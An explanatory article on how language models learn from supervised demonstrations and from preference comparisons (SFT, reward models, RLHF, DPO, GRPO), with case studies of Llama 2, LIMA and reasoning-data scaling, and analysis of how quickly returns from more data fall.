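# Returns from supervised fine-tuning data and from preference data in language model training

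## What are demonstrations and preference comparisons, and how does a model learn from them?

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on very large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Turning a base model into an assistant takes further training, much of it on two kinds of data. A demonstration is a prompt with one answer for the model to imitate. A preference comparison is a prompt with two answers and a label that marks the better one. Both cost money, and each further example usually improves the model less than the one before it, so a team with a fixed budget has to decide how much of each kind to buy and when to switch from one to the other. How quickly the gain shrinks depends on the task, the model and the source of the data.

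### The stages of training

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability the model gives to the answers in a set of demonstrations, so the model replies like an assistant. Preference tuning, meaning any training on preference comparisons, normally follows. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own answers and an automatic check, such as whether the result is correct or a test passes, determines the reward.

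The pattern goes back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that came before ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and another 31,000, without human labels, for reinforcement learning. Later recipes use more data and different sequences of stages. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used roughly a million demonstrations and a million comparisons, then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, was trained first on a fairly small set of demonstrations, then with large-scale reinforcement learning, then with SFT on about 800,000 examples, and finally with more reinforcement learning. Several newer recipes train specialist models separately and then merge their skills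 into one model. Training on demonstrations before preferences is therefore common, but not required.

### One prompt, two kinds of data

To make a demonstration, an annotator writes an answer to a prompt. For the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old, in two sentences, why the sky is blue," the annotator might write, "Sunlight is a mix of every colour, and air bounces the blue part around much more than the red. That blue light then reaches your eyes from all over the sky." The annotator has to know the science, explain it at a child's level and keep to two sentences.

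To make a comparison, the annotator chooses between two answers written by a model. Answer A is "Sunlight has every colour in it, and air scatters blue the most. So blue light comes at you from everywhere you look." Answer B is "Scattering intensity varies with the inverse fourth power of wavelength. Short wavelengths therefore dominate diffuse sky radiation." The annotator chooses A because B, though correct, is useless to a child. Lambert stresses that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other, and that both may be right or both wrong.

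Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and had them rank four to nine answers at once. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36, but those pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent examples, the model overfit in a single pass through the data, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together. The number of pairs in a dataset can therefore overstate how much annotators contributed.

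The meaning of a label also depends on the instructions annotators receive. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they collected training data, then asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers often leave the annotator's role unstated. An annotator may be standing in for the designers, giving evidence about some fact, or exercising authority on behalf of the public. Disagreement between annotators is noise if they are standing in for the designers, but it may be what the developer should record if they are acting for the public.

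### How a model learns from a demonstration

The SFT loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the demonstrated answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of demonstrations and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over that set. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Since the model writes one token at a time, that probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

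$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it. Each token has its own term, so training pushes up the probability of every token of the answer. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22 = 2.52, and most of it comes from the token the model found unlikely. The prompt's own tokens add nothing, because developers mask them out. The aim is to learn to answer users, and predicting what users will type is a different task.

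### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A comparison gives no target text, so the training method has to turn "A is better than B" into something numerical. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests between two items. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of winning depends on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

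The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

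This is a convenient simplification that reduces everything people care about in an answer to one number. Lambert notes that real preferences may not fit on a single scale, since someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The simplification still works well enough that most of the field relies on it.

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single score for an answer. Its loss is

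$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\mathcal{D}$ now for the set of comparisons. If the preferred answer leads by one point, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31.

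Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model produced by SFT. The term $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could push the model toward kinds of answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

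### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs a second model and a training loop in which the language model keeps writing new answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither and trains on fixed pairs of answers.

The derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective has a known form:

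$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It is the reference model with high-reward answers made likelier and low-reward answers less likely. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can run backwards, to express the reward in terms of the model. Write $\Delta^*(y)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability between the reference model and $\pi^*$, that is, $\log \pi^*(y\mid x)$ minus $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Then

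$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\Delta^*(y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the term cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and $\Delta_\theta$ for its changes in log-probability, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

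A positive $\Delta_\theta(y)$ means the model is now more likely to write answer $y$ than the reference model is. DPO therefore compares how much the likelihood of each of the two answers has changed since training began.

In an example with invented numbers, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reference model gives the preferred answer, A, a log-probability of −40 and the other answer, B, −44. The table shows the loss at the start of training and for three possible later states of the model.

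| State of the model | Log-probability of A | Log-probability of B | Change in A | Change in B | A's change minus B's | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −44 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| First | −38 | −47 | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.47 |
| Second | −43 | −52 | −3 | −8 | 5 | 0.47 |
| Third | −42 | −41 | −2 | +3 | −5 | 0.97 |

The first and second states have the same loss because B fell five units relative to A in both. Yet the model has become about seven times more likely to write the good answer in the first state, and about twenty times less likely in the second. Lambert reports that in real training, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one by more. Where the lost probability goes is not well understood.

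DPO also weights its updates, giving more weight to a pair that the model ranks incorrectly, as in the third state, than to one it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they removed this weighting.

In the original DPO experiments, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF. Reinforcement learning did slightly better in several later comparisons, according to Lambert, who still recommends starting with DPO-style methods because they are much simpler. One suspected reason is that DPO's fixed pairs often come from other models or from earlier versions of the model being trained, while reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model in its current state.

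### Methods that need no pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which *KTO* (2024) introduced, trains a model on single answers, each labelled desirable or undesirable. This suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that chat products gather. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) recommends KTO where feedback is scarce or lopsided.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this avoids training a second model, typically as big as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO is a common choice for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If one answer in a group of four passes the check, training favours that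 answer over the other three. If all four fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A model that almost never produces the right kind of answer therefore learns very little from this sort of training, a problem known as cold start.

### What one example can teach

A demonstration gives the model a target for every token, so a 200-token answer provides 200 targets. But the loss treats that answer as the only right one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise by rewriting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. The implied reward is zero for every answer except an exact copy of the demonstration, so an equally good explanation of the blue sky in different words gets a reward of zero. They also point out that early mistakes can compound, because in use the model continues from its own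 text, which demonstrations do not contain.

A comparison's label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, and in practice it carries less because annotators disagree. Annotators for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If the two answers are equally likely to win, the standard formula for a noisy yes-or-no signal implies that one annotator's label carries only about 0.15 bits of information about another's choice. The label also omits how much better the preferred answer is. Annotators often rate the strength of their preference on a scale, but developers usually reduce the rating to a win or loss before training.

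Annotators can compare answers that none of them could have written. Judging is easier than writing, for both people and models. Someone who could never write a fine sonnet can often tell which of two is better, so comparisons may keep helping after imitation has stopped helping. A comparison also shows the model what to avoid, which a demonstration cannot do. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) write that demonstrations give a direct signal but take expert time, while comparative judgements may be easier to collect but offer less direct supervision. Finding out which is better value requires measurement, because counting the bits in each doesn't show how useful those bits are to a particular model.

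### Measuring the return

The marginal return on a kind of data is the improvement gained from the next example of it, or from the next dollar spent on it. Write $S(d,p)$ for a model's score after training on $d$ demonstrations and $p$ comparisons. One more example rarely moves the score enough to detect, so researchers add a block of $k$ examples and take the average:

$$\text{marginal return on demonstrations} \approx \frac{S(d+k,\,p) - S(d,\,p)}{k}$$

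If the first 1,000 demonstrations raise a score from 40 to 50 and the next 1,000 raise it to 53, the marginal return has dropped from ten points per thousand to three. The formula contains $p$ as well as $d$ because the value of another demonstration can depend on how many comparisons the team already has. Dividing the marginal return by the price of an example gives the return per dollar.

The result then depends on which score is used. The training loss is a poor choice. Ouyang and colleagues found that the SFT loss on held-out data got worse after one pass through the demonstrations, while human ratings of the answers kept improving over further passes. Researchers mostly use three other measures.

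Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, human or model, prefers the model's answer to one from a fixed reference. A win rate of 50% means parity. Win rates are hard to interpret without knowing the reference. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had some worked examples in its prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, going from 85% to 95% takes about three times the gain in underlying score that going from 50% to 60% does, so a win-rate curve can flatten while the answers are still improving at a steady pace. Model judges are also known to favor longer answers.

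Benchmark accuracy is the share of test items a model gets right. The two most important benchmarks here are GSM8K and IFEval. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and a model scores when its final answer is correct. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions that a program can check, such as starting every sentence of a poem with the letter g. Raghavendra and colleagues use both, along with win rates for summarisation and general helpfulness. An automatic check doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but it covers only what a program can verify.

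Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the annotator's preferred answer higher. Random guessing gets 50%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% on the labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% on other labelers. That is close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another, but a reward model could exceed that rate. If it always picked the majority's favourite, it would match a given annotator more often than two annotators match each other, perhaps 84% of the time if every annotator sided with the majority equally often. Still, much of the gap between the models' accuracy and 100% comes from disagreement between people, which extra comparisons can't remove.

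## Why did the Llama 2 team stop collecting demonstrations?

In 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of base models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Llama 2-Chat, the assistants it trained from them. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that the team paid people to write 27,540 demonstrations, then stopped and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. This decision made the relative returns from the two kinds of data a standard question. The team stopped collecting demonstrations because the fine-tuned model was often writing answers about as good as the annotators' own.

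### Stopping at 27,540

The team began with public instruction datasets but found that many of the third-party examples lacked variety and quality, especially for training a model to hold a conversation. It set aside millions of them and commissioned a smaller, better set from outside vendors. Touvron and colleagues write that results "notably improved" but give no figures.

These demonstrations took skill to write. The annotator typically made up both the prompt and the answer, such as a request for a poem to help memorise the first ten chemical elements, followed by the poem. Candidates sat four tests, which covered grammar, reading comprehension, judging answers and writing them. Reviewers fixed small faults in the finished work and rejected answers that needed major changes.

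The team had noticed that demonstrations from different vendors could produce markedly different models, so it also checked the quality of its data. It compared 180 of the annotators' answers by hand with answers from the model fine-tuned on their work, and was surprised to find that the model's answers were often competitive. The team concluded that it could move annotation effort to preference comparisons.

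The team also collected demonstrations for safety, with annotators writing prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer and a safe reply to each. After a few thousand of these, the team switched entirely to RLHF. By then, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

### What Meta collected instead

Meta collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as it added annotators and they became quicker. It collected 1,418,091 in total, about 51 for every demonstration. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated their preference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure.

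The team collected comparisons weekly because each round of training changed the kind of answers Llama 2-Chat wrote, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on. Before each new round, the team gathered fresh comparisons of the latest model's answers. It also kept about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets in the reward models' training data because it had seen no harm from them, though it had been much less willing to use third-party demonstrations.

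Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on the growing collection of comparisons to see whether more data still helped. Larger models were more accurate, and accuracy had not levelled off by the end. The team took this as a sign that more comparisons would bring further improvement. However, each batch added newer data, so the curve mixes the effects of more data and fresher data.

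The comparisons also became harder to judge as the model improved. Annotators more often faced two good answers, and they rated a sharply higher share of pairs as nearly tied. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the final reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 63.2% of pairs overall. It agreed on 80.7% of the pairs with a "significantly better" answer, but on only 54.7% of the near-ties, which is little better than guessing. A late batch of 200,000 comparisons may therefore have been less informative than its size suggests.

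For most of the project, Meta used the reward models for rejection sampling, in which the language model generates several answers to a prompt and the team fine-tunes it on the one the reward model scores highest, much as it would on a demonstration. In the last stage, Meta also used them for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

Meta stopped buying handwritten demonstrations, but it kept training the model to imitate chosen answers, now generated by the model itself through rejection sampling. In one safety experiment, Meta fine-tuned the base model on about 0.9 million helpfulness examples, using the same procedure it had first used on the annotators' demonstrations. Meta had collected only 27,540 handwritten demonstrations, so nearly all of those examples must have come from elsewhere.

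### The team's reasons

At first, many on the team preferred demonstrations because they give a denser signal, with a target for every token. Reinforcement learning was known to be unstable, and it seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to researchers in natural language processing. Touvron and colleagues explain what changed their minds in a passage headed "Beyond Human Supervision".

The team's first reasons were cost and speed. The Llama 2 paper describes reinforcement learning as highly effective for the money and time it took, but gives no prices for demonstrations or preference data, so nobody outside Meta can calculate the return per dollar.

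The team also saw a limit to imitation. Annotators vary a good deal in how well they write, and a model trained on all their answers learns from the careless ones too. The team believed that even at its best, such a model could write no better than its most skilled annotators. Comparisons don't have this limit, because people can judge answers they could not have written.

Their last reason was that people are more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them. Ten people who each write a poem will produce ten different poems, some of them bad, but they may largely agree about which of two poems is worse. A reward model trained on these comparisons soon learns to give bad answers low scores, and RLHF then makes those answers rarer. Touvron and colleagues found that the worst answers gradually disappeared from one version of Llama 2-Chat to the next.

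The evidence that annotators agree more when comparing answers than when writing them is weaker than the argument for it. Touvron and colleagues write only that annotators are "arguably" more consistent when they compare. In the team's final tests of helpfulness, three people judged each pair of answers, and their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest when the two models were closely matched. There is no equivalent figure for writing, and it isn't obvious how to calculate one.

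### The precedent in InstructGPT

OpenAI's earlier data for InstructGPT also contained many more comparisons than demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues had 12,725 demonstrations and 33,207 comparison prompts. The rankings for those prompts yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, or 16 to 94 per demonstration. Meta's ratio of 51 falls within that range, although Meta's annotators judged one pair at a time, so their comparisons overlap less.

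OpenAI bought even less separate writing than the figure of 12,725 suggests. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the prompts. Early in the project, they would write one general instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned this into several demonstrations by sampling different sets of the examples. The answers to labeler-written prompts were also short, averaging 38 tokens.

### How far the check supports the decision

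If the 180-example check was sound, and the model's answers were already as good as those of the people it was imitating, then it would have learned little from more of those people's answers to similar prompts.

But there is little to show how sound the comparison was. Touvron and colleagues report no win rate, and they don't describe who judged the answers or whether the judges knew which ones came from the model. "Often competitive" could mean that the model won half the time or a third of the time. Even an exact tie on 180 examples would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and a careful test of parity would need more than a count of wins.

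A bigger gap is that the team reports no run in which it spent the same money on more demonstrations. Nobody can compare the two marginal returns, because Meta published a curve only for comparisons, showing how reward-model accuracy grew as more were collected. The comparisons clearly helped. Human raters preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and called another 31.5% a tie, which puts the two about level. But we can't tell from that result what another 50,000 demonstrations would have done. The comparisons also brought in many new prompts, which the team reused in training, so some of the gain may have come from the prompts rather than the labels.

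Better writers might have kept demonstrations useful for longer. The check compared the model with whichever annotators had written those 180 answers, but the ceiling the team describes depends on the best annotators it could find. A model may match the typical annotator well before it matches the best one. The differences between vendors also suggest that who writes the demonstrations matters a good deal.

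Another possibility is to collect demonstrations for harder prompts. A model can match annotators on everyday requests and still fail on problems that a specialist would solve. Meta did make its prompts harder, but while collecting comparisons. It first asked annotators for fairly simple prompts, then for more complex ones and ones that would teach the model new skills.

Demonstrations can also teach a model a skill it lacks, and Meta used them this way. The team collected 1,000 demonstrations about dates, with questions such as "How long ago did Barack Obama become president?", each marked with the date it was asked. When the team then tried dozens of examples by hand, the model consistently organized its knowledge by date.

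In Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), Thomas Scialom, one of the project's leaders, said that the team had rushed from the first Llama to the second and concentrated on natural language, and that the resulting model was "not that good at code or mathematics". The largest Llama 2 base model solved 56.8% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K, against 92% for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The team's human evaluation of helpfulness used about 4,000 prompts, none of them on coding or reasoning. If the 180 examples the team checked came from similar material, they could not have exposed these weaknesses. More demonstrations might not have fixed the weaknesses, but the check gave no grounds for ruling out that they would.

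Stopping was still a sensible bet for a team in a hurry to build a chat assistant, mainly in English, with the annotators it had. Its total of 27,540 demonstrations depended on all of those conditions, so that number is a poor guide to how many another project needs.

### What Meta did in Llama 3

A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described six rounds of training. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons and new demonstrations, and ran SFT followed by DPO. Models wrote most of the demonstrations. For annotators' prompts, the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers and a reward model chose the best. Meta generated further examples for particular skills, including more than 2.7 million for coding, and added only small amounts of human-curated data. After choosing the better of two answers, an annotator could also improve it by editing the text or telling the model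 what to change. The improved version ranked above both originals.

Scialom went further on the Latent Space podcast in 2024, saying that this stage of Llama 3's training used basically no human-written answers, only synthetic data from Llama 2. This is hard to reconcile with Lambert's view that models of Llama 2's generation were too unreliable to produce or supervise training data, and that this changed when models as capable as GPT-4 arrived. Part of the explanation may be that Meta filtered the models' answers before training on them. It ran generated code through automatic tests, scored answers for quality and removed near-duplicates. Lambert also says that within a year or two of Llama 2, models had become far better than people at writing answers.

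## How fast do returns from more demonstrations fall?

The Llama 2 team stopped at 27,540 demonstrations without measuring what another batch would have added. Other researchers have measured this by training copies of a model on sets of increasing size. Some found no improvement beyond the first few thousand examples, while others found scores still rising at 100,000. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the demonstrations taught and how the researchers scored the models.

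### The claim that 1,000 examples are enough

The best-known case for small demonstration sets is *LIMA* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, some of them at Meta. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations and used no preference data. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

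Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models, choosing the better answer or neither. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of prompts. The figure was 58% against Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations.

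These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won outright on 57% of prompts. The researchers also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Separate groups of them wrote training prompts and test prompts, but they acknowledge that the groups had a good deal of contact. Even so, the result was striking for 1,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough, and the return from adding more should soon drop to almost nothing.

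They tested this by fine-tuning a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on growing samples of Stack Exchange answers. ChatGPT graded the fine-tuned model's responses for helpfulness on a six-point scale. The grade stayed flat as the data grew 16-fold. But every example came from the same source, and a grade for general helpfulness may be more sensitive to a change of tone than to a mistake in a calculation.

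### A power law in the number of examples

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) repeated the exercise with tests that mostly have right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on training sets that grew from 100 examples to all the available data. The tasks were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), coding, instruction following (IFEval) and "multihop" questions, which require combining two facts. For example, a model might have to identify the actress who played a certain role and then name the government post she later held.

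Scores kept rising with more data and roughly followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

$P$ is the score in per cent and $D$ is the number of demonstrations. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task, and a larger $b$ means a flatter curve.

To see what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers from Llama 3 models by type of mistake. Gains in formatting levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest. Reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full training set.

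They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using the judging instructions from *LIMA*, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time. If a judge prefers a friendly wrong answer to a terse correct one, its scores will not show whether a model is improving at mathematics. This explains much of the flat curve in *LIMA*.

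Raghavendra and colleagues also challenged the idea that later training adds no knowledge. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended, then fine-tuned the model on the events. The base model then answered 37% of the two-step questions correctly, while a copy first trained on multihop reasoning with older material answered 55%. Demonstrations of a skill can therefore make later demonstrations more useful, and a curve for one dataset doesn't show this.

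### What a doubling buys

Under the power law, doubling the data multiplies the score by $2^{1/b}$, so the gain in points is

$$P(2D) - P(D) = \left(2^{1/b} - 1\right)P(D)$$

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the fitted constants are $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$, so each doubling raises the score by 9.5% of its current value. The table shows the same calculation for all five datasets on which Raghavendra and colleagues trained this model. Conifer and Dolly are both training sets for instruction following, and IFEval is the test used for both.

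| Training data | Examples available | Relative gain per doubling | Points gained, 1,000 to 2,000 | Points gained, 10,000 to 20,000 | Points gained, 100,000 to 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,500 | 9.5% | 4.5 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Multihop questions | 2,700 | 9.3% | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Instructions (Conifer) | 5,000 | 6.0% | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 15,000 | 3.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
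| Coding | 10,000 | 3.0% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The return on each new example falls as the dataset grows, even though the number of points per doubling rises from left to right in the table. Teams pay for examples, and each doubling takes ten times as many as the one to its left. In mathematics, the gain per thousand new examples is 4.5 points at the start, 0.6 at 10,000 examples and 0.08 at 100,000, so it falls by a factor of about seven with every tenfold increase in the data.

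The right-hand column is entirely extrapolated, because none of the datasets comes close to 100,000 examples. Even within the tested range, the curve can fit poorly. For multihop questions, it gives 28% at 1,000 examples, while the model scored 36%.

The formula also fails when extrapolated far enough, because a power law eventually exceeds the benchmark's maximum score. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GSM8K, the fitted constants are 32.07 and 9.07, and the curve passes 100% at about 30,000 examples and reaches 114% at 100,000. Worse, the formula makes the gain from each doubling of the data proportional to the score, so it predicts the largest gains just below the maximum, where the fewest points remain. The real curve must flatten before then. A formula with an upper limit would be more sensible, but that limit would be hard to estimate from five or six data points per curve, all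 well below the maximum.

### How much information a task needs

Part of the dispute was about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition based on the length of computer programs:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

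$P$ now stands for a program, and $P_\theta$ for that program with access to a pretrained model's weights, $\theta$. The complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. The program has to contain everything that adapts the model to the task, such as a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small file of extra weights. The hypothesis is now that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when the program can use a pretrained model.

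The programs were very short. Olmo 3 32B, an open model, scored below 30% on GSM8K before any adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph of text, raised its score to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as long, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not do substantially better.

Both sides can be right under this definition. Raghavendra and colleagues, and Lambert in his textbook, took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best possible score, and objected that they don't. Because the definition includes a target score, the same task can be superficial at 70% but not at 90%. This also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count, and the program lengths they report are only upper bounds because a shorter program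 may exist.

The definition is also not much help in budgeting for demonstrations. It counts the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, so a 500-byte prompt could be the result of a long search through a large dataset. The results are good evidence that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs for these tasks, but they don't show how many demonstrations a team has to buy to elicit it.

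### Small and large sets of reasoning demonstrations

The debate resumed in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out their steps at length before they answer. A demonstration for these models can run to thousands of tokens and usually comes from a stronger model.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut a set of 59,029 questions, mostly mathematics and science, to 1,000. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two existing models could solve, then selected from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with longer working. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 questions took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 26.7% to 50%, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 49% to 56.6%.

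Sets of 1,000 examples chosen at random, for length alone, or for variety alone scored about 30 percentage points lower on AIME on average than the curated 1,000, a difference of about nine problems out of 30. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the curated 1,000. LIMO, another small curated set from 2025, follows a similar approach.

But the plateau applied to one pool of questions and one source of answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model of the same size on 800,000 examples of its own, and that model scored 72.6% on AIME and 62.1% on GPQA. The two datasets differ in more than size, so it isn't clear how much of the lead comes from the number of examples. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match the larger set.

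Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a much larger dataset in *OpenThoughts*, a project to create open reasoning datasets. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build it, then scaled the best recipe to 1.2 million examples. In comparisons that all started from a model with 7 billion parameters, models trained on their data outperformed models trained on LIMO or on a revised version of the s1 set. The small sets may suit larger models better, because those have more ability for a few examples to bring out.

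The project's results show how easily the effect of more data can be confused with the effect of better data. Its successive datasets had about 17,000, 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million examples, and the resulting models scored 12.7%, 25.3%, 38.7% and 53.3% on the 2025 AIME. The last step added only a fifth more data but raised the score by about as many points as the previous ninefold increase. Better questions and a better source of answers must account for most of the last gain.

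Two other projects varied the number of examples while keeping the recipe the same. In *Z1* (2025), a model trained on coding-based reasoning data had an average benchmark score of 48.5 with 16,000 randomly chosen examples, 50.1 with 64,000 and 53.1 with the full 107,000. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested demonstrations for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 24.3% of a set of real software problems after training on 10,000 examples, 26.3% after 31,600 and 39.7% after 100,000.

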